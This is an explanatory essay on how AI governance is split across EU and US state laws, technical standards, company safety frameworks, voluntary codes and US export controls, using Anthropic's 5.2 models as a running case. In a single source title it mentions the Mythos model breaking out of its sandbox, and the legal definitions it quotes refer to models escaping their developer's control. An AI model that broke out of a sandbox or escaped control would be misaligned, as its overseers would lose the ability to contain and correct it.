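# Fragmentation of AI governance across laws, standards, company safety frameworks and export rules

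## What are the rules for AI, and what does it mean to call them fragmented?

AI governance is the rules and expectations that shape how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Legislatures pass laws, committees of engineers agree on technical standards, AI companies publish safety policies for their own models, export-control offices decide who abroad may have advanced chips, and governments sign declarations and treaties. Each of these texts or decisions is an *instrument*. Because no one has authority over all these rule-makers, scholars and officials often call AI governance fragmented, a word that can mean at least three different things.

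Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released in November 2026, is an example of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available. Customers can buy access from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, so the same model reaches users under many legal systems at once. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, a counterpart with looser safeguards, only to verified organisations in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

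Selling the model in the European Union brings it under the EU's AI Act. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. A second law, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish details of how they try to prevent public safety risks. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out its plan, about two weeks before the deadline, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported.

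Anthropic also applies its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets thresholds of dangerous capability that trigger stricter precautions. The company judged that it had not crossed its second biology threshold with the 5.2 models, nor a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with the biology judgment but disputed the one about AI research. METR, an independent testing group, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold, though with a different internal model of similar ability. His objection does not bind Anthropic, because the company decides for itself when it has crossed its thresholds.

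METR, Frontier Design and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic lists outside evaluation and external certifications among its voluntary commitments. Certificates for AI management are based on technical standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Developers of advanced AI are also covered by a code of conduct that the G7 governments issued in 2023, but no one can enforce it.

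Export rules affected the model's predecessor most. On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, but only for those two models, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that the department could impose similar controls on future models from any lab.

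### Five kinds of instrument

The instruments that bear on Fable fall into five kinds.

| Kind | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | How fast it can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laws | Legislatures, such as those of the EU and California | Companies that build, sell or use AI in the territory | Regulators and courts | Months to years |
| Technical standards | Standards bodies, largely through committees of industry experts | No one, unless a law or contract requires the standard | Auditors and customers | Usually years |
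| Company safety frameworks | The developer | The developer | The developer's own management, under outside criticism | Whenever the company decides |
| Export rules | A government department (in the US, Commerce) | Exporters of the controlled chips, software or models | The same department, through licences and penalties | Hours to months |
| Declarations and treaties | Governments, sometimes with companies | Declarations: no one. Treaties: the states that ratify them | Mostly pressure from other governments | One summit for a declaration, years for a treaty |

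Governments act on AI at very different speeds. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply in June, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. The EU needed two years to make its first substantive amendment to the AI Act, a regulation known as the AI Omnibus. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before duties for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, would have begun. The amendment delayed those duties by sixteen months, to December 2027, and companies that had prepared for August learned of the delay very late.

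A single law can also split enforcement among several bodies. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office polices general-purpose models, and national authorities police most other AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers AI that the EU's own institutions use (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*).

Lawyers also sort instruments into *hard law* and *soft law*. Hard law consists of binding rules that someone can enforce, and includes laws, export rules and ratified treaties. Soft law is non-binding, and includes declarations, principles, voluntary codes, company frameworks and most standards. Governments also issue soft law. The White House's National AI Policy Framework of March 2026, for example, is four pages long and imposes no obligations on anyone, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built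 in Real Time*.

Some voluntary rules are backed by binding ones. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, Meta did not, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to show that it does some other way. In June 2026, the US government set up a voluntary review of new frontier models before their release, at almost the same time as the letter to Anthropic. The lawyers writing in Mondaq put "voluntary" in quotation marks because a company that declines has already seen the effect of an export order.

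### Norms, regimes and regime complexes

A *norm* is a shared expectation about proper conduct. One example is testing a powerful model before release, which appears in several instruments. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies agreed with the White House on safeguards that included security testing. Anthropic's commitments include testing before deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has entered voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate models for national security risks. The norm is distinct from these texts because it could survive the repeal of one of them or fade while they all remained in place.

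Political scientists use *regime* more broadly. Under Stephen Krasner's standard 1982 definition, a regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge in one area of international relations. For AI, a principle might be that developers bear responsibility for large-scale harm, and a norm might be that they test models before release. The EU's requirement to publish a summary of training content is a rule, and the steps the Commission follows to investigate a provider are a procedure.

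The hardest condition to meet in Krasner's definition is that expectations "converge", and expectations about AI do so on some points but hardly at all on others. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the United States' approach to digital technology as led by markets, the EU's by rights and China's by the state. For instance, China's 2023 measures on generative AI restrict chatbots from producing content about the "subversion of state power", an aim that the European and American rules do not share.

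A concept that asks for less agreement is the *regime complex*: a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same issue with no agreed hierarchy among them. Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, introduced it in 2004 with a case far from computing, the question of who owns the genes in seeds and wild plants. For most of history nobody did, and anyone could take a sample. As plant breeding and later genetic engineering raised the value of those genes, at least five international institutions came to make rules about them:

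- UPOV, a convention that protects the rights of commercial plant breeders
- the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO)
- an international network of crop research centres with large gene banks
- the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property
- the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity

Largely the same governments belonged to several of these bodies, but they sent agriculture ministries to one, environment ministries to another and trade negotiators to a third, and the bodies adopted different rules. Governments also practised *forum shopping*, which means taking an issue to the institution most likely to give them the result they want. Developing countries pressed their claims at the FAO, which they dominated. The United States took its claims to the trade talks, where it could offer market access in exchange for stronger patent protection.

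Raustiala and Victor found that the contradictions arose mostly at the "joints" between institutions, where no one had the authority to settle them. Negotiators avoided resolving them by using broad wording that each country could interpret for itself. When that stopped working, they negotiated again, and a new FAO treaty in 2002 dealt with many of the accumulated inconsistencies. So the members of a regime complex can repair it, but in this case that took about two decades.

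The concept fits AI only loosely. All five plant institutions were international, and Raustiala and Victor treated national law mainly as an influence on them. In AI, most of the binding rules are national or European, and private companies write some of the most detailed rules. The Carnegie Endowment nevertheless argued for applying the concept to AI, on the grounds that AI raises too many separate problems for one institution and that treaties take too long to negotiate. It also warned of gaps, duplication and forum shopping.

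The label "fragmented" seems right, although AI governance does contain some hierarchies. EU law takes precedence over the law of its member states, and a valid US federal statute overrides a state one. But no rule ranks these separate legal systems against each other, so none settles whether the AI Act or an American export order prevails when both apply to the same model.

### Three meanings of fragmentation

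Someone who calls AI governance fragmented may mean that there are many instruments, that the instruments conflict, or that there is no hierarchy among them. Any of these can be true without the others.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act show that AI rules can be numerous without conflicting. Within the supply chain, both place duties only on the developers of frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier AI laws have converged in approach but differ in scope. American bills typically determine which companies they cover by the amount of computation used in training, together with a cost or revenue threshold. The EU sets its thresholds lower and can also designate smaller models directly. A developer may have to file similar paperwork several times, but these differences do not prevent it from complying with all of the laws. California and New York are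 also both subject to Congress, which could override their laws.

Rules can conflict even when it is clear which one takes precedence. A draft bill that two members of the US House of Representatives released in June 2026 would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build models, unless Congress renews the ban. The ban would cover laws such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress passed that provision, it would contradict the California law, but the federal rule would clearly prevail.

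The plant case shows that rules can lack a hierarchy without conflicting. In 1983 the FAO declared all plant genetic resources a heritage of mankind, open to everyone. This clashed with the breeders' rights that UPOV protected, and eight industrialised countries entered formal reservations. By 1991 developing countries had come to see their wild plants as an asset worth owning. The FAO then recognised states' sovereign rights over them in almost the same words as the draft biodiversity convention, though neither body outranked the other.

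For AI, the most useful definition of *fragmentation* is the broadest: the division of authority over one issue among separate instruments and bodies, whether or not they conflict. Whether they do has to be checked case by case, and the remedy depends on the answer. If the problem is duplicated paperwork, regulators can accept one another's documents. When rules contradict one another, someone has to give way, which requires negotiation if there is no hierarchy.

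### From principles to enforcement, 2019 to 2026

The earliest international texts on AI were not binding. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles for AI in 2019, and the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed them within weeks. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The pace picked up in 2023. China's binding rules on generative AI took effect in August, President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October, and in November twenty-eight nations at a summit in Britain agreed to commission a shared scientific report. That month the United States also widened its licence requirement for advanced chips to cover companies with Chinese parents wherever they operate, according to National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its first bans, on practices such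 as social scoring, applied from February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. From 2025, governments loosened some rules and tightened others. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in May the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the new requirements of a four-month-old worldwide chip-licensing rule. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to act against state AI laws, but SB 53 still took effect within weeks. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models, days after the Omnibus had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Commerce Department's export office, BIS (2026), issued a rule on 15 November to stop restricted users from reaching advanced chips remotely through data centres in third countries. Democrats had won both houses of Congress earlier that month, but Lau,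 Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may still move faster than Congress on AI.

Governance that has grown up this way raises three questions. The first is which instruments build on which, and whether most of the connections run through a few of them. The second is whether those instruments last or decay, losing their effect through repeal, postponement, non-enforcement or disuse. The third is how other governments and companies respond when one of them abandons a norm it had supported, such as testing before release, and whether they keep to it, weaken their own rules or abandon it too.

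## How do laws, standards and company safety frameworks depend on one another?

AI laws leave much of their detail to other documents. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate but gives no figure, leaving committees of engineers to fill in the detail. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow a safety plan but lets them decide most of what goes into it. To know its legal duties, a company therefore has to read documents that no legislature wrote, and its duties can change when someone revises one of them.

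### From the AI Act to technical standards

The EU has regulated products such as toys and lifts in this way since the 1980s. Its legislature sets *essential requirements*, which are broad statements of what a product must achieve, and engineers work out how to achieve them. For software that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act treats as high-risk, the steps are these:

1. The Act sets the requirements. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible.
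2. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn those requirements into things an engineer can check. Their members are national standards institutes, and many of the experts who do the drafting work for industry.
3. The national institutes vote on the draft.
4. The Commission compares the result with the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is now a *harmonised standard*.
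5. A provider that follows the standard gains a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show that it does not.

Harmonised standards remain voluntary, but a provider that does not apply them has to prove compliance by other means. For some biometric systems, a provider that applies the standards in full may assess its own product. Otherwise, an accredited outside body must assess it.

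A standard creates a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act only if it is officially cited. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may impress customers, but it does not create that presumption. The European committee has worked on a separate quality-management standard because ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

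Critics object that some of these questions, such as how much a hiring tool's error rate may differ between men and women, are political and should not be left to engineers alone. Defenders usually reply that a legislature could not keep such detail up to date. But the AI standards have also been late, which was one reason the EU postponed its high-risk duties. If the standards bodies fail altogether, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption.

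### From the AI Act to the Code of Practice

There were no harmonised standards for general-purpose models when the EU AI Act's duties for their providers began in August 2025. The Act allowed a code of practice to serve in the meantime. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part, according to the European Commission.

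The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only models with *systemic risk*, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that this covers perhaps 5 to 15 companies worldwide.

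*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what companies promise when they sign its safety chapter. Each company writes a safety framework and gives the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. Before it puts a model on the market, it identifies and analyses the model's systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It then sends the AI Office a Model Report justifying its decision to release the model.

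Signing the Code has a weaker legal effect than following a harmonised standard. The Code's opening objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Signatories mainly gain an easier relationship with their regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they keep to the Code. During the first year, the AI Office also treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every measure. That period ended on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

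Companies that do not sign the Code must report their own measures and explain how these meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's, and warns them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. So although the Code is voluntary and adds no obligations to the Act, the Commission will probably use it to assess even the companies that refused to sign it.

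By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI, along with many smaller European firms to which the safety chapter probably does not apply. The list still did not include Meta or any Chinese developer, which is a considerable gap given how widely companies use Chinese models.

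### How company frameworks came before the laws

The safety frameworks that the Code requires began as the companies' own idea. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu were among them, and four more joined later.

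Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to explain how the company would assess its models before release and set the thresholds at which risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. No one could enforce these promises and several signatories missed the deadline, but about a dozen companies had published a framework by the end of 2025.

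Most of the frameworks follow the same pattern. The company chooses which dangers to track, nearly always biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and often AI that speeds up AI research. For each danger, it sets a threshold for worrying capability, such as giving real help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. It then tests its models for that capability. A model that reaches the threshold needs better protection against theft and stronger safeguards on its use, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The framework also specifies who in the company makes the decision.

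A company picks the thresholds in its safety framework, designs many of the tests and interprets the results. Until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, it could also ignore its framework without breaking any law written specifically to make companies follow them.

### Three American states make the frameworks compulsory

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate frontier models. He then convened a working group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to carry out the recommendations in the group's June 2025 report. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency.

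In the findings of the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature credits the major developers with making safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but adds that not all of them report consistently enough to protect the public. SB 53 therefore requires every *large frontier developer* to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The term covers companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

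The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using its models internally. The law does not set any of the thresholds, but it makes the company's own framework binding, because a developer that fails to follow it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

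That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. SB 53 also bans false or misleading statements, but it exempts those that a company made reasonably and in good faith. In a dispute like the one over whether Anthropic's 5.2 models had crossed its threshold for AI research, California's attorney general would have to show that the company had departed from its own safety framework, which is difficult where the framework leaves the judgement to the company.

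Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since copied much of it. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, but the final version largely replaced that bill's wording with California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois followed in July with a law that repeats most of SB 53 word for word.

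All three laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds, cover the same ten subjects and define catastrophic risk the same way. They differ mainly in procedure.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
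| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| What a federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole law, if the federal rule also requires audits |

New York's law also leaves more room for new requirements. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue rules and consider further reporting duties. A large developer that has not filed a disclosure statement with this office may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White call some of New York's provisions, including the 72-hour deadline, a marked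 departure from California's.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but late amendments removed the requirement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Drafts of New York's law also included audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final law left them out. Illinois then became the first state to enact an independent audit requirement, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

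Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audit measures companies against their own standards. An auditor can find that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but the law doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the test was any good.

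Lawyers disagree about how uniform these laws are. Levi and colleagues call them part of an emerging patchwork. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to form a de facto national standard, since developers will operate their models in all three states. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers put the three states' share of the American AI market at roughly 40%. "National standard" seems the better description of the laws' requirements for the content of frameworks, but the rules on deadlines, filings and audits are still a patchwork.

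### From one standard to another

Voluntary standards also overlap. Three matter most for large developers. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023, divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023, addresses similar tasks through a management system that an outside body can certify. The third is a questionnaire, run by the OECD since February 2025, that asks companies how they apply the code of conduct from the G7's "Hiroshima process". About twenty organisations answered in the first round, and their answers are public.

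A company that uses more than one of these can reduce duplicate work with the help of a *crosswalk*, a table that matches the requirements of one instrument to those of another. NIST's website has crosswalks from its framework to ISO/IEC 42001 and to guidelines from Singapore and Japan. The Japanese guidelines include the Hiroshima principles, so a company can indirectly trace a path from NIST's framework to the G7's code.

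Under NIST's framework, for example, an organisation decides whether to proceed with developing or deploying a system. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation assesses risks against criteria it has set, and separately assesses the system's effects on individuals and society. Companies answering the Hiroshima questionnaire explain how they identify and evaluate risks. One well-kept file of risk assessments could supply most of the evidence for all three.

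Two passages matched in a crosswalk cover the same subject, but satisfying one does not necessarily satisfy the other. An ISO auditor looks for a working management system with records and internal reviews, while NIST does not certify anyone and the OECD does not grade the answers it publishes. Crosswalks have no legal force unless a law or contract grants it.

Standards do enter the laws by other routes. All three state laws require a developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework. Samwald and colleagues let signatories of the EU's Code rely on international standards as far as these cover the same ground. For protecting models against theft, they point to a report by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, so that report is now a reference point for compliance with European law.

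### One duty in many texts

Nearly all of these instruments contain some version of one duty, which is to assess a powerful model for severe risks before releasing it.

| Instrument | When the duty applies | Which risks | What happens if the risk is too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments | The company has signed | Severe risks, with thresholds the company sets | The company does not develop or deploy the model |
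| EU AI Act, through the Code | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Four named risks and any others the company identifies | The company does not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Mass casualties or damage above $1 billion, by three routes | Whatever the company's framework provides |
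| NIST framework | The organisation chooses to use it | Any risk to people, organisations or the environment | The organisation decides whether to proceed |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation wants a certificate, or a contract requires one | Risks by the organisation's own criteria, and effects on society | The organisation treats the risk by its own criteria |
| Hiroshima questionnaire | The company chooses to answer | Risks the company describes | Nothing fixed |

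Suppose a developer with revenue of $2 billion has signed the Code and trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. It plans to release the model in Europe and the United States in 2028, when all three state laws will apply in full.

A company can start with a single framework. For the Code, the framework must have measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and the company must finalise it at least two weeks before the release. For the states, it must cover the ten subjects. New York's wording is slightly more demanding because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them. A framework that meets New York's test should therefore pass in all three states. The company can leave trade secrets out of the version it publishes for the states,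 but the AI Office gets the full text.

The definitions begin to matter at the next step, the tests. The states define *catastrophic risk* as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The Code's four named risks are weapons of the same kinds, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

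The first three of the Code's risks largely match the states' list, and one set of tests can cover both. But a model that could deceive voters on a large scale would fall under harmful manipulation in Europe, while the state laws would not cover it in most cases. A cyberattack that did $300 million in damage would also fall short of the states' definition, whereas the Code sets no dollar minimum.

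The company must then decide whether to go ahead. Under the Code, it may proceed only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests, and it must defend that finding to the AI Office. The company also writes these criteria itself, but a regulator with the power to fine it will read them. The state laws require the company only to explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards as part of the decision. They contain no separate rule against releasing a dangerous model, so a developer would break the law by releasing one if its own framework forbids it, but not if its framework is more permissive.

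Developers usually publish a *system card* with each model, a long document that describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. All three states accept a system card in place of a separate transparency report if it contains the required summaries, so developers can use one document for all three laws. Illinois also requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

A report written for a product launch will not satisfy the Code, which requires a Model Report explaining under what foreseeable conditions the justification for the release would stop holding. The Model Report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test and outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. Few companies would want to publish all of that. The Model Report does not replace the states' documents either, because it goes to the AI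 Office and the states require publication. The states also expect, every three months or on another agreed schedule, a summary of any assessment of the risks from the company's internal use of its models, which a launch report does not provide.

A smaller model or a smaller developer would reduce the duties in the three states but not in the EU. If the same company had used 3 × 10^25 operations, the EU's duties would still apply in full, but the states' would not apply at all. A start-up with revenue of $200 million and the larger model would also face the full EU duties. In the three states, it would have to report critical incidents and provide a basic transparency report, with facts such as the release date and intended uses, but it would not need a framework or a summary of catastrophic risks.

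### When one side changes

The state laws enforce whatever framework a company currently has, so when the company rewrites its framework, its legal duty becomes stricter or looser to match. A developer can raise a threshold that its next model would otherwise cross, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The Code is stricter, because an updated framework must remain at least "state-of-the-art" and the company must send it to the AI Office within five business days. European rules therefore make it harder for companies that have signed the Code to weaken a framework that American states enforce, unless those companies write separate frameworks for Europe and the United States.

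A Texas law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's guidance on generative AI or with another recognised framework. If NIST rewrites the guidance, the defence changes without a vote by the Texas legislature.

Other links must be renewed when a document is revised. The EU's presumption of conformity applies only to the edition of a standard cited in the Official Journal, so a new edition has no legal effect until the European Commission cites it. A signature on the Code likewise covers only the text that the company signed. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years, and the Commission will invite signatories to sign any new version. They can decline, and they can withdraw from the Code at any time. A company that withdraws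 loses the easier way to prove compliance with the Act, but its duties under the Act remain. If the EU repealed those duties, companies would no longer need the Code to prove compliance and would have much less reason to follow it.

California lets a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's once a state office has approved the federal rule as equivalent or stricter. If a federal agency later weakened its rule, the office would have to revoke its approval, and the developer would be back under the state's 15-day deadline without any action by Congress or the state legislature.

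A crosswalk goes out of date when NIST or ISO publishes a new edition, because its table still points to the old clauses until someone updates it. Laws copied from another state can become outdated in the same way. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. If the legislature followed a recommendation to raise the threshold, New York and Illinois would remain at 10^26 operations until their own legislatures changed theirs.

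## What do export rules add, and how do they fit with the rest?

Export rules govern who may receive a product, so a developer can comply with every safety law that applies to its model and still lose the right to supply it abroad. In the United States, the Department of Commerce writes these rules, issues the licences and penalises violations, and it does not need any other government's consent. In June 2026 it used the rules to restrict two AI models, ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing.

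### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce authority over civilian products that could also serve military or intelligence purposes. Its export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations. To find out whether a shipment needs a licence, an exporter has to answer four questions:

- What is the item? BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, falls under entry 3A090.
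- Where is it going? The same chip may need a licence for China but not for Canada.
- Who is the *end user*, the person or organisation that will finally use it? BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and some rules cover any company whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country.
- What will the end user do with it? Work for certain foreign military-intelligence services can trigger a licence requirement even if the item is not on the list.

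The requirement still applies to an item after its first sale. A German buyer who sends a controlled chip on to China needs an American licence for that *re-export*. The rules also cover some chips made abroad with American technology.

A company can also export technology without sending it abroad. If an Indian engineer on a temporary visa reads controlled source code in a San Francisco office, US law treats this as an export to India. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains this rule on *deemed exports*, which applies to any release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons.

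Most of these duties come from published rules that apply to everyone. But BIS can also privately notify a single company that a particular export now needs a licence, in what lawyers call an *"is informed" letter*. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that it does not need their approval to send such a letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

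### The chip rules, from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts that they covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making chips. In a later notice, BIS said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

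Nvidia then designed chips for China that exchanged data with one another just slowly enough to stay under the limit. In October 2023 BIS replaced that limit with one on performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop resale through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 it added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips rely on. By then the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and of its own chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

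The Biden administration went much further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and capped the number of chips that many of them could buy. It also added the weights of the most advanced models to the control list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

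Just before that, exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country, wherever those companies operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rules did not restrict rentals, so Chinese companies could still rent the same chips remotely from data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out.

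The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips would take a little over a year to perform the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach the American states' threshold of 10^26. So a Chinese company that stays under the limit could probably still train a useful model at one site, but not a frontier model in any reasonable time.

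The rule also applies to chips already sold. A foreign data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips needs authorisation from BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to explain its checks, BIS will presume the exporter knows of a restricted use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.

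Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, except for chips going to companies headquartered in the United States. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need them, unless they involve only approved entities. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS made these changes without first asking for public comment.

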